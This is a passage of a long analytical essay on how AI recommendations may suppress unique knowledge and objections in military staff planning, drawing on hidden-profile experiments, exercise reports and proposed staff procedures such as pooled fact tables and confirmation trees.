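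| Officers who see the AI's answer | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| One | 86.3% |
| Two | 84.7% |
| Three or more | 80.0% |

If one officer follows the AI, its answer counts as one strong vote among five, but if three do, it alone determines the outcome. The best result here is still below the 88.1% that the staff would reach by collecting everyone's private view and weighing the AI's answer against them, but it requires no calculation or change in how the officers vote. It does require a commander willing to keep the AI's answer from most of the staff.

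A later paper, *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making*, reports that as a crowd grows, wrong advice does more harm relative to the good that correct advice does, so larger crowds should receive less AI advice. For example, fifteen officers who are each right 70% of the time would reach the right majority 95% of the time without an AI. If they all followed an AI that is right 80% of the time, their accuracy would fall by 15 points, compared with under four for a staff of five. Atwell and Twyman (2023), in *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, make a related point about search engines and business software. Information that improves each person's judgment may not improve the group's if everyone attends to the same information in the same way.

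None of this helps in the river example if the AI has read only the shared file, because all three officers prefer the bridge anyway. Personalised advice protects only judgments that people would have got right working separately.

### Forecasters who did not follow the models

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests there are limits to how far an AI's errors spread. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, published in May 2026, Theodor Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

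Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed these errors. He compared the crowd's forecasts before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 on 179 questions that were open at both times. The forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but they also moved towards what eventually happened. After he accounted for the outcomes, the remaining shift towards the models' predictions was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

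This is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. Spiro calculated that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he measured. He also took the "after" forecasts from February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and many forecasters may never have used it. He then compared them with the predictions of models released later. Metaculus combines forecasts by a median, which hardly moves if a few people copy a chatbot. Its forecasters also had little reason to copy one, because their average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model.

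The last point may be the most applicable to a staff. People who are much better than the AI at the task, and have seen proof of it, can probably use its advice without giving up their own judgment. Metaculus forecasters get that proof every time a question closes, but staff officers seldom get it.

Spiro also found, more worryingly for a staff, that the models were most biased on the subjects where people had already been most biased before ChatGPT appeared, with a correlation of 0.87. That figure rests on only five categories of question, but the pattern is plausible because models learn from what people write. If it holds, an AI will often make mistakes the staff would have made anyway. Its advice would then silence few good objections, because hardly anybody would have one, but it would make the shared mistake seem confirmed.

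### The experiment that is missing

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have compared how many unique facts come up when every group member sees an AI's recommendation and when only one does. Among the studies that come close, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) used a hidden profile and measured how often groups repeated public facts and how many private facts about the best candidate came out. In one condition, the language model worked with individuals instead of the whole group. Those groups spent less of their discussion repeating public facts, but the number of private facts that came out did not change significantly. In both this study and *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), the model acted as a facilitator and did not recommend a candidate. Hsu (2026), in *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, also counted unique facts,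 but varied what the AI did in the chat rather than who saw its advice.

In *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025), people running rival firms received advice on prices and output that was either the same for everyone or tailored to each firm. They could not communicate and had no unique facts to share. Tailored advice had a stronger effect on their choices, so private advice may not leave people more independent. If every officer has a personal assistant that argues persuasively in that officer's own terms, the staff may end up more uniform than if everyone had read the same bland summary.

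The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Three-person groups would work on a hidden-profile task in one of three conditions, with an AI that had read only the shared facts recommending the wrong option to every member, to one member or to nobody. The researchers would count only the unique facts that members volunteered. In Zercher and colleagues' study, teams without an AI mentioned 39% of their unique facts, with a standard deviation between teams of 17 percentage points. By the standard power formula, about 45 groups in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall. The experiment would therefore need roughly 400 people, fewer than twice as many as Zercher and colleagues had. To measure objections separately, the researchers could have members write down their doubts before the meeting and then check which ones they raise.

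## What has been seen in military headquarters

Nobody seems to have run a hidden-profile experiment on a military staff consulting one AI source. The evidence from headquarters is mostly articles in which officers and instructors describe what they noticed while planning with an AI. Most describe exercises at staff colleges and training centres, and one describes planning for a real command. They show how officers reacted to an AI's answer, but seldom what the same officers would have done without it.

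### A plan that ignored its resources

The incident most like the river example happened at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, during a war game set in the Pacific that Wilcox and Metcalf describe. The players were officers learning to staff a theater army, the headquarters that runs Army operations across a region. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had seen problems in earlier games and discouraged the team from using it at the outset. The team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed it.

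The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The players realised this about thirty minutes into the game, but one still answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the plan anchored the team's thinking, delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

An officer clearly used an AI's answer to counter an objection here, but this is one remark by one person, and the team did find the flaw. It is also hard to tell why that took half an hour. Perhaps nobody thought about resources, or perhaps somebody did and kept quiet because the plan looked authoritative. Only the second explanation would resemble the case of the five officers who each hid a doubt. A team without Donovan might also have needed half an hour to find a flaw in its own plan.

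Wilcox and Metcalf's other case, from 1 July 2025, involved Army strategists in training who had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. They did not defer to Donovan, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. But they never considered Taiwan, and Donovan's answers never mentioned it. The lead facilitator noticed because he had seen other classes leave it out since Taiwan faded from the news. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about the unforeseen. A simpler explanation is that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so Donovan had the same material as the students. Rejecting an AI's recommendation does little to help a group notice something that both have missed.

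Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. They also argue strongly against handing planning to AI, so they had reason to notice the moments that supported their case.

### Staffs that gave the AI a different job

During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, 101st Airborne officers used AI for drafting but not for writing courses of action, according to their article for the Modern War Institute. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which left its subordinate units two-thirds of the planning time. The executive officer took useful questions from the AI into the synchronization meeting, such as what would happen to the fires plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. Only the staff could answer that, and the fires officer was probably the one who knew.

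The AI got unit names wrong, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate movement), invented control measures and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors, which the three officers credit to training and discipline. But an officer who can check a unit's name against the division order has no similar way to check whether the bridge is a better choice than the ford. The officers could also report only errors that somebody noticed.

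Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, describes how his team at US Forces Japan used AI models in real campaign planning, mostly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on classified networks. The planners asked for several ways to define the command's roles, missions and functions, which was their central question. Every answer was tidy and defensible, but each failed in a different place, usually by making one role subordinate to another. The planners studied these failures and eventually recommended that the commander accept three separate roles instead of picking the framing that fitted best.

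The planners there had to find the fault in each AI answer, so no single answer could become the staff's starting point. Denzel has also seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as "an acceptable stand-in for decision", though he does not say how many. He thinks plans that give weight to every objective are dangerous because they invite agreement and hide the choices that somebody ought to dispute. An officer with a doubt has little to object to in a plan that seems to include everything. This is one planner's account of a method he favours, and nobody knows whether another method would have served the command worse.

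In a war game at the Army's Command and General Staff College, an AI's explanation of its ruling revealed an assumption the officers had not noticed they were making. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) reports that a model comparable to GPT-4.1 judged the result of each turn. In the third turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The AI ruled that the friendly force would keep 75% of its strength and the enemy would fall to 40%, which the staff found far too optimistic. When they asked why, it cited the air and artillery support, which it had counted as fully available. The officers had assumed the support would have only a marginal effect.

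The organisers re-ran the turn with weaker support, and the friendly force kept between 55% and 70% of its strength. They say this proved the AI's logic was sound, but it shows only that its estimates changed in a sensible direction. The same article reports that the AI kept favouring the friendly side when officers gave it very detailed prompts, and gave more realistic results when the prompts were simpler. One person's wording could therefore change the result that the whole staff saw. The officers did uncover their assumption, because they distrusted the AI's answer and asked for its reasons, which the War College player apparently did not do.

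### Whom officers ask

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College ran five planning exercises in 2024–25 and gave a small number of students a language model in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on surveys and the vendor's usage records. Students used the model most in mission analysis, an early stage of planning. Those who kept using it in later stages reported better answers, perhaps because only the most enthusiastic students were still using it.

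Students also used the model less for work in their own specialty. An artillery officer said he was much more eager to use it when an exercise made him a sustainment or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields, and those who consulted the model often found its answers redundant. They mostly took their questions to one another.

This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the officers who hold unique facts are the least likely to rely on an AI for their own field. Officers covering somebody else's field are more worrying, because they use the AI most and are worst placed to see its mistakes. Smaller staffs would have more such officers. Richards and Arrington want to use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, including the running estimates, but they warn that cutting too much human expertise would leave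 the headquarters fragile.

Chapa and Cantu regard the low use as a problem. They recommend requiring teams to bring in the AI's output at set checkpoints, including when they compare courses of action. That would make a shared AI recommendation part of the routine. The effect would probably depend on whether officers had written down their own analysis before the checkpoint.

### How far to trust these accounts

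None of these cases had a control group, and the people who wrote them up had taken part or taught the course. Two other trials compared people with AI, but they measured the product and not the discussion.

Richards and Arrington report that at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97% of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action were rated viable. The vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and one operator called the result an "80 percent solution". Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Air Force team saw no hallucinations (invented facts), whereas planning algorithms in other recent Air Force tests had made subtle errors. The colonel in charge cautioned that the comparison with human planners had many caveats. A viable plan also isn't necessarily the best one. In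 the river-crossing example, both crossings are viable, so an AI could score 100% while recommending the bridge every time.

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the other trial, in which 14 students at the Command and General Staff College took about five hours to complete a mission analysis and two students with AI agents took two hours. The organisers rated the AI briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. The AI briefing lacked a risk assessment, which the organisers traced to gaps in their instructions to the agents. The agent that wrote the slides worked only from the other agents' summaries, so anything missing from those summaries could not reach the commander. The trial had only one team on each side, so it is weak evidence about staffs in general. It also did not examine what information 14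 people might have shared with one another that two could not.

Some of the AI's errors are typical of older models. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that in a May 2025 game, Donovan guessed at movement times instead of calculating them. It also could not reason about geography and did not remember earlier sessions unless users managed this. The contract did not pay for fixes, so Donovan did not improve. A plan from two months later that ignored resources looks like the same kind of weakness, and GPT-4o is now far behind the best models.

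People's reactions may carry over, though even those depend on the AI's reputation. The Marines' students knew that language models make things up, which is partly why they asked the AI little about their own fields. Officers who have seen a stronger model be right for months would have better grounds for relying on the AI's approval, and would less often be wrong. The AI's answer may also come sooner. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, so the options could arrive before anyone has formed a view.

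### How a staff differs from a group of students

The best evidence on how information spreads through a real staff is 46 years old and involves no AI. Kaplan (1980), in *Information Flow in Battalion Command Groups*, tracked individual facts through 13 US Army battalion command groups, each with seven principal members, before simulated battles. Controllers playing the brigade staff briefed the officers one by one from a script. Each officer received some facts that nobody else did, except that the commander and the operations officer heard theirs together. The groups then planned for three to four hours, and afterwards everyone answered 35 multiple-choice questions about those facts.

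The officers recalled 81% of what their own briefers had told them. They also needed facts that only a colleague had received. When the colleague still remembered such a fact, the officer who needed it knew it 63% of the time. A fact from a briefing therefore reached a colleague who needed it only about half the time (0.81 × 0.63 = 51%).

| Officer | Needed facts from this officer that others later knew | Needed facts from others that this officer later knew |
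|---|---|---|
| Commander | 76% (with operations) | 68% |
| Operations | 76% (with commander) | 63% |
| Intelligence | 69% | 51% |
| Air liaison | 60% | 62% |
| Fires | 47% | 74% |
| Personnel | 45% | 52% |
| Logistics | 45% | 67% |

Specialist roles seem to have helped. Officers knew 63% of the facts they needed from colleagues but only 37% of those they did not, so the groups had some idea of who needed which facts. If officers remembered what colleagues told them as well as they remembered their own briefings (81%), colleagues passed on about 78% of the needed facts (0.63 / 0.81). The student teams without AI in Zercher and colleagues' experiment mentioned 39% of their unique facts. The comparison is loose, because the officers had hours instead of thirty minutes and did not hold facts that counted against a favourite option.

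Written estimates should help too, since the students in Lightle and colleagues' experiment found the best candidate every time when they could keep their sheets. But the estimates have to be current. Smith (1998), in *Incorporating Feedback Into the Military Decisionmaking Process to Improve Decisionmaking Performance*, collected recurring faults that observers had reported from the Army's two main training centres, including that staffs rarely updated the estimates they had prepared at home. An AI that read an outdated estimate would present its old facts in newly written prose, which could make them look current.

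Differences in rank probably make it harder for unique facts to reach the rest of the staff. In Kaplan's groups, colleagues retained most from the two highest-ranking officers and least from personnel and logistics. The logistics officer at the river, who knows about the depot and the blocked road, is therefore in one of the weakest positions on the staff to be heard. Battalion commanders who got more of their own information across received less from their staffs (a correlation of −0.68). Kaplan mentions that a few commanders interrupted and corrected officers. Smith notes that a commander decides alone, so an officer with a good objection has only one person to convince. But the research he reviews found that leaders rely too heavily on their advisers and weight them too equally, even when one is unreliable. A commander who did this with three sections that had all consulted the same AI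 would count its answer three times.

Smith's observers found that the commander of the medical company often had no time to join the planning because of operational duties, so the medical facts came from someone with less experience. An AI draft is most tempting when the staff is short of people. A division operations officer told the two War College teachers who wrote Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* that in a crisis it is often easier "to edit than create". The teachers expect officers under the stress of combat to accept the machine's answer, which is plausible, but they have not measured it.

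Officers and AI systems often cannot access the same information. Smith's observers described logistics officers who did their own mission analysis at a separate site and took no part in developing or war-gaming courses of action. Fires officers attended war games only as observers. Classification is another barrier. The 101st Airborne's tools ran on a connected, unclassified network, and the officers doubted that such tools would work in a real operation.

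A staff is probably better than a student group at passing routine facts to the right person. But it may be no better, or even worse, at dropping a plan the senior officers like when a junior specialist has a fact that counts against it.

### A test on officers

The US Air Force already has a model for the test materials. In *Overcoming Groupthink Bias with Groupware*, Boyle, Wolfe and Kimble (1997) asked groups of four to rank three companies' bids for an intelligence-gathering system against ten criteria. The best bid met eight. Every member saw the two it failed, but the eight it met were divided among the members. The worst bid met only five, and every member saw all five. The subjects were mostly undergraduates, and they only had to count criteria. A test on officers would replace the bids with courses of action that require judgment, and divide the information among members in the same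 way.

Researchers could plant the facts of a problem like the river crossing the way Kaplan did, by having each officer's counterpart give a separate briefing. An AI that had read only the shared file would recommend the bridge. A third of the staffs would read its answer before meeting. Another third would discuss the problem, record a provisional choice and then read the answer, with enough time left to reopen the discussion. The rest would have no AI. Some staffs should also get an AI that had read everything and was right, because if the AI were always wrong, staffs could do well simply by distrusting it.

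The researchers would count volunteered facts and compare the doubts officers wrote down with what they said, as with three-person groups. They would also note which doubts reached the commander. Writing down a doubt may make an officer more likely to voice it, so some staffs should record their doubts only after the meeting.

The number of staffs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that 33% of staffs choose the ford when they see the AI's answer first and 57% when they see it last. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

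7.85 × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.57 × 0.43) / (0.57 − 0.33)² = 63.5

or 64 staffs. Halving the gap quadruples the number. Counting facts takes fewer staffs, because each meeting gives a score instead of a single right or wrong answer. The smallest estimate below assumes that staffs differ from one another about as much as Kaplan's did. Their scores for needed facts ran from 44% to 76%, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly ten points.

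| What the researchers compare | Staffs per condition | Staffs for three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices, 33% against 45% | 256 | 768 |
| Right choices, 33% against 57% | 64 | 192 |
| Unique facts mentioned, a ten-point gap, if staffs vary like Zercher and colleagues' student teams | about 45 | about 135 |
| The same gap, if staffs vary like Kaplan's battalions | about 15 | about 45 |

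Kaplan tested what people knew afterwards, not what they said, so the estimate in the last row may be optimistic. Nobody has measured how often officers keep objections to themselves, so there is no basis yet for a similar estimate of that.

Real staffs are too scarce for the larger versions of the experiment. The Army programme that exercises corps and divisions covers up to five ten-day exercises, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *2024 MCTP Key Observations*. Staff colleges are more promising. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes two student staff groups, 14C and 14D, checking an AI's account of enemy reactions in November 2025. If the college has about 17 sections of four groups, with 14 officers per group, a year's class would make 136 staffs of seven, and 192 staffs could be reached in about a year and a half. These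 figures are a guess from the group numbers. Using each staff for all three conditions would be quicker, but officers who had been through one hidden profile would look for the next.

Counting what people say is slow. The master's paper *Everybody's Talking at Me* (1999) analysed videotape of an Army artillery operations centre in a simulated battle, and coded 135 of the 1,035 minutes. If 192 staffs met for an hour each, researchers would have 85 times as many minutes to code as that paper did, though transcription tools like the one the 101st used would now do some of the work.

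Richards and Arrington have asked the Pentagon to designate one headquarters as a testbed for AI-enabled staffs. The testbed could show whether a smaller staff can keep up with the work, but it would supply only one of the 192.

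## Staff procedures that bring out unique knowledge and objections

Psychologists have tried many procedures to help groups solve hidden profiles, usually with students and with mostly discouraging results. A 2006 review by Greitemeyer and colleagues found that groups still favoured shared facts after researchers told them to collect information before stating preferences, held them accountable for the decision, or warned them that members' information differed. The remedies that worked tended to change things a real group can't control, such as the amount of information in the problem. A staff could use a few of the other successful remedies, and the US Air Force tested one of them in 1997.

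### Collecting facts instead of totals

Boyle and colleagues asked 48 groups of four to rank three companies' bids. Each member first studied the bids alone for 20 minutes and ranked them privately. Nearly all put the worst bid first. The members then gave back their notes and met in their groups.

Some groups could start talking at once. In others, each member first silently recorded which criteria they remembered each bid meeting or missing. The researchers also varied the tools. Some groups had only paper, while others had laptops with software that merged the members' entries into one grid on the wall, with a bar for each bid showing how many criteria it met. In a control condition, every member had all the facts.

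| How the group worked | Ranked the best bid first | Average minutes to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Silent recording, then a common display | 7 of 8 | 8.4 |
| Common display, no silent recording | 7 of 9 | 8.4 |
| Silent recording on paper | 2 of 9 | 10.8 |
| Paper, talking from the start | 9 of 11 | 16.3 |
| Every member had all the facts | 11 of 11 | 7.1 |

The groups that prepared in silence with only their own papers did much worse than the groups that started talking right away. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty. Boyle and colleagues think the extra time alone made members surer of the bid they already liked. On the videotapes, these groups discussed facts that everyone had, and when somebody mentioned a unique fact, nobody worked out what it meant for the ranking. Silent preparation did no harm when the display followed it, because everyone's facts were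 on the wall before the discussion began.

Groups using the display were not clearly more accurate than groups that only talked, but they needed roughly half the time, though the timings may leave out the silent recording. The display's main value may be that it makes private preparation safe, which matters to a staff because its sections prepare separately anyway.

A companion study suggests another reason the private sheets did harm. In *Information Sharing in Face-to-Face, Teleconferencing, and Electronic Chat Groups*, Graetz, Kimble and colleagues (1997) gave the same three bids to 37 groups whose members could keep their checklists. Two judges listened to or read the discussions. In some groups, members went through the criteria together, saying which bids met each one while somebody kept a tally. In others, each member in turn reported how many criteria each bid met on their own list.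 Successful groups were clearly more likely to go through the criteria together.

The second method, adding the four members' totals, reverses the ranking of the bids in this case. Each member's list showed the worst bid meeting five criteria, the middle one four and the best one two, so the sums are 20, 16 and 8. The true scores are 5, 6 and 8. The ranking reverses because the sum counts each criterion once for every member who can see it.

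The three officers at the river would make the same mistake if each reported a total. Each has three facts for the ford and four for the bridge, so the bridge would win 12 to 9. If somebody lists every fact once, the ford wins 7 to 4. A chief of staff who asks each section to score the courses of action and then adds up the scores counts the shared facts once for every section. Carefully chosen weights would not help.

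The way members communicated also mattered in the companion study. Eleven of the 12 groups that met face to face and all 14 that talked on an open telephone line got the ranking right, but only five of the 11 that typed in a chat window did. The chat groups took almost 14 minutes, against six face to face and under five by telephone, and found the task more frustrating. These results suggest that a headquarters with sections at several sites should pool facts by talking, or by having each section fill in its part of a common table, rather than in a chat channel.

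Typing might still help a junior officer who doesn't want to raise an awkward fact in front of a colonel. *The Eyes Have It* (McLeod, Baron and colleagues, 1997) compared groups that met face to face with groups that used computers, either anonymously or under their own names. The results challenged the theory that such systems improve decisions by making minority opinions easier to express. Anonymity also keeps a staff from asking whoever contributed a fact where it came from.

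The Air Force results probably overstate how well a table would work in a headquarters. In a pilot with 15 groups, the bids also contained irrelevant details, and most groups in every condition chose the worst bid. The researchers then removed the irrelevant details and put the rest in bullet points. Running estimates contain many details that don't bear on a given decision, so someone has to cut them before the meeting and may cut relevant ones by mistake. Each bid also either met or missed each criterion, and all criteria counted equally. The experiments therefore show how a staff can pool its facts, but not how it should weigh facts that differ in importance, such as those about a fuel depot and a rehearsal.

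### Telling members who knows what

Another way to get facts mentioned is to announce who has them. *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum, 1995) reports an experiment on giving group members expert roles, in which warning members that their information differed was ineffective. But *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) lists explicitly assigning expert roles among the few interventions that had improved groups' decisions. An announced role probably works better than the warning because it tells the others whom to ask.

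It also seems to matter how many people know who is better informed. Social Science Space describes an experiment in which one member of each group had more information than the others, and the researchers varied how many colleagues knew this before the discussion. Groups discussed unique facts much more thoroughly when a majority knew than when half or fewer did. So it would not be enough for the chief of staff alone to know that the logistics officer has the latest road reports.

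Staff officers already have announced roles, and in Kaplan's battalions they were fairly good at passing facts to the people who needed them. A general reminder that the fires officer knows about guns would add little. Saying which officer has information on the question at hand might help more, for instance that logistics received a new report on the bridge road that morning. This is an inference, because researchers gave these roles to students who had no titles. The Air Force researchers told every member that they might be the expert on some of the information, but the groups that prepared silently on paper still failed.

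### Making a group weigh what it hears

Hollingshead (1993), in *Information, Influence and Technology in Group Decision-Making*, compared groups that had to choose the best option with groups that had to rank all the options. Each three-person group made an investment decision in which one company was objectively the best, but members could discover this only by sharing their information. The groups also varied in whether they met in person or over a computer network, and in whether they could consult their information during the discussion. Most groups missed the best company, but those that met in person and had to rank all the companies were the most likely to find it.

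According to Hollingshead, a group seldom considers the right option unless somebody already favours it or the task makes the group examine every option. Ranking makes the group examine every option, but a group can examine an option and still dismiss the evidence for it. The groups that Greitemeyer and colleagues studied also had to agree on a ranking of three options, and they put the best one first in only 7% of hidden profiles. Ranking takes little effort, and a staff that compares courses of action does it anyway, but ranking alone can't be relied on to produce the right decision. With only two options it adds nothing, since choosing one already ranks them both.

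A chief of staff can also keep unique facts in the discussion by repeating them, as the leaders of Larson and colleagues' medical teams did. Repetition gives the others a second chance to take in a fact they missed. The evidence is only observational, because those leaders chose what to repeat and nobody assigned other leaders not to repeat facts. A leader who already favours one course of action could just as easily repeat the facts that support it.

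Training seems to change how groups talk more than what they decide. Klocke tested it on 30 groups of three people who already knew one another. Before choosing an airline pilot, each group did a jigsaw puzzle. In one version, each member held some pieces that nobody else had, to show why unique pieces matter. In another, each member first solved the puzzle alone in one colour, and then the group found that only a new colour would work. An experimenter explained the parallel with group decisions, illustrated the bias with an example of friends planning a holiday, and asked the members to avoid it. Control groups did a puzzle without the lesson.

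Both kinds of training led groups to discuss more of the 40 facts. The training on preferences also made members less likely to argue for and believe whatever suited their first choice, but the training on unique facts did not make groups less likely to repeat shared ones. Neither significantly improved the decisions. With only ten groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But Klocke found that decision quality had almost no relation to how many facts a group discussed. Groups did better when their members fairly considered facts that counted against their first choice.

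Klocke's survey of earlier work includes two other successful methods that a staff could imitate. Postmes, Spears and Cihangir got groups used to being critical by having them first discuss a policy proposal that nearly everyone disliked, and the groups then made better decisions. Galinsky and Kray also improved decisions by prompting people to think about how things might have turned out differently. An officer could get some of the same effect by asking the staff to assume for ten minutes that the bridge is gone, though this is a looser version of the experiment and may not work as well.

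Several weak remedies may work better together. Donovan, in *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, combined techniques from earlier research into one training program and tested it on 44 groups of four students who ran an imaginary film studio. Trained groups made significantly better decisions and shared more unique information than untrained ones. The experiment compared the whole program with no training, so it can't show which parts a staff could leave out when time is short.

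A staff has one structural advantage over these groups: it advises a commander and doesn't have to reach a unanimous vote. The National Communication Association's *Why Can’t Groups Focus on New Information?* (2009) reports research suggesting that dividing a group into a decision-maker and advisers may increase its attention to unique information. Greitemeyer and colleagues had wondered whether one person should combine scattered knowledge, using a group as a source of facts. This would favour having the commander read the pooled facts before hearing the staff's recommendation. The drawback is that the decision then depends on one person's early preferences.

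### Keeping preferences open

Some of the best evidence supports real disagreement among members. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked students privately which of four airline pilots they preferred, then used the answers to form groups of three that had to choose one of the pilots. In some groups, all three members favoured the same wrong candidate. In others, members disagreed, with either one or none of them favouring the right candidate.

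Two of the 28 like-minded groups (7%) found the best candidate, compared with 12 of the 46 groups (26%) whose members disagreed but were all wrong, and 26 of the 42 (62%) whose members disagreed and included one who was right. It made no difference whether two members opposed one or all three favoured different people.

In the videotapes, groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for like-minded groups. They mentioned 71% of the facts instead of 54%, and repeated facts about twice as often. One like-minded group announced its preferences and finished without mentioning any facts. The groups that disagreed were only slightly less inclined to bring up shared facts first, but they were much more even-handed about which facts they returned to. In longer discussions, members also talked more about the candidate whom nobody had favoured, which led some groups to choose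 him.

This appears to contradict the 1985 election experiment, in which groups split between two wrong candidates did no better than groups that leaned towards one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues offer two explanations. The 1985 groups split two against two, and evenly matched factions may influence each other differently from a lone dissenter or three separate opinions. More importantly, Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement through the facts they handed out, but students did not always prefer the candidate their facts favoured. At most 15 of the 57 groups had the planned pattern of preferences. Poor memory is a less likely explanation, since the 2006 students also had to give back their sheets, although they had 25 minutes to learn them.

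The second explanation is convincing, because the later experiment sorted groups by what members actually preferred. But it does not fully settle what would happen in a headquarters. The students in 2006 had weak preferences, since the three wrong candidates looked equally good on paper. Klocke gave members stronger reasons to disagree and found that they argued more one-sidedly for their own candidates, even though they judged the facts more fairly. Disagreement seemed to help his untrained groups decide well, but there were only ten such groups and the result was barely significant. Officers who have worked on rival plans for a week might also argue one-sidedly, and the most forceful speaker's plan might be chosen regardless of its merits.

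Pretended disagreement has worked less well than real disagreement. Greitemeyer and colleagues had groups make four decisions, with members taking turns arguing for each option. With practice, the share of unique facts these groups mentioned rose from 37% in the first decision to 49% in the last, while groups that talked freely did not improve. But no group of either kind found the best option in a hidden profile unless at least one member had favoured it from the start. In the 2006 experiment, groups with real disagreement found the best option about a quarter of the time even when no member had favoured it at the start.

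A chief of staff can't order officers to disagree sincerely, but can find out whether they disagree by having each one privately submit a written preference, so that they don't influence one another. If they all prefer the same option, that would be a reason to spend longer on the option nobody wants. A better remedy would be to give the problem to someone who hasn't seen the plan, such as a planner from another cell, though the other cell would lose that planner for an hour or two.

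### Judging before the AI answers

An AI recommendation can turn a split staff into a unanimous one before its members have discussed the question. The remedy is to collect people's judgments before they see the AI's, as in the calculation where five officers did best when the staff counted their private views separately. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a simple version of this, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case separately, and if they agree, their shared answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, decides between them.

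Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides. They used ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and whether a defendant would be arrested again. They simulated the tree by pairing the recorded answers of people who had judged without AI help, so nobody worked in it. The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

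The tree did better because people are stubborn. When the AI was right and disagreed with them, people who received its advice changed their minds only 34% of the time, while a fresh second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. But stubbornness helps when the AI is wrong. People kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI's advice contradicted it, while the second person rejected the AI's error only 47% of the time.

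The tree was about 10 points better than AI advice when the AI was right and about 12 points worse when it was wrong. The tree did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If those two gaps stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage with an AI that was right less than about 53% of the time.

The same method can be applied to two officers who are each right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, if their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer in three situations:

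- The first officer and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The first officer is right, the AI is wrong, and the second officer backs the first: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098.
- The first officer is wrong, the AI is right, and the second officer backs the AI: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

Together these come to 82.6% accuracy, nearly as high as a vote of five officers without an AI (83.7%). The second officer is needed only 38% of the time, so the procedure takes far less of the staff's time than the vote. Berger and colleagues found that the tree gains most when the second person is more skilled, which suggests giving that job to the most experienced planner available.

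But none of the ten data sets involved a hidden profile, and the tree can't solve one. At the river, an officer and an AI that have both read the shared file and one running estimate agree on the bridge. Following the tree then means accepting the bridge without consulting anyone else.

Asking officers for independent judgments before they have heard one another's facts also conflicts with the research on early preferences, which found that naming a favourite too soon did a lot of harm. It would protect the officers from the AI's influence but commit them to the wrong crossing. The staff can avoid both problems by pooling the facts first, then asking for private judgments, and only then showing the AI's answer.

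### A session at the river

Suppose the chief of staff has an hour with the three officers. They have brought their running estimates, nobody has seen an AI recommendation yet, and all three privately lean towards the bridge.

The chief first asks each officer to write down every current fact in their own field that bears on either crossing, one line per fact, with its source and time. The officers shouldn't try to pick out the unique facts, because they don't know what the others have read. They also leave out recommendations and totals. The chief asks what they would want to know if the brigade had to use the ford, since an officer who expects to use the bridge may not think the radar's coverage of the ford is worth mentioning.

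An assistant combines the lists and the facts from the division order in one table on the wall. If two officers write the same fact, it gets one row.

| Fact | Favours | Who had it before the session |
|---|---|---|
| The northern route is shorter | Ford | All three |
| The enemy has moved a tank company away from the ford | Ford | Intelligence |
| The enemy seldom flies drones there | Ford | Intelligence |
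| There is a fuel depot near the ford | Ford | Logistics |
| Another unit's trucks will clog the bridge road for two days | Ford | Logistics |
| The guns can cover the ford from their current positions | Ford | Fires |
| The radar that finds enemy guns reaches the ford | Ford | Fires |
| The bridge can carry tanks | Bridge | All three |
| The brigade has rehearsed a crossing at the bridge | Bridge | All three |
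| The far bank at the bridge offers cover | Bridge | All three |
| A neighbouring brigade is close enough to help at the bridge | Bridge | All three |

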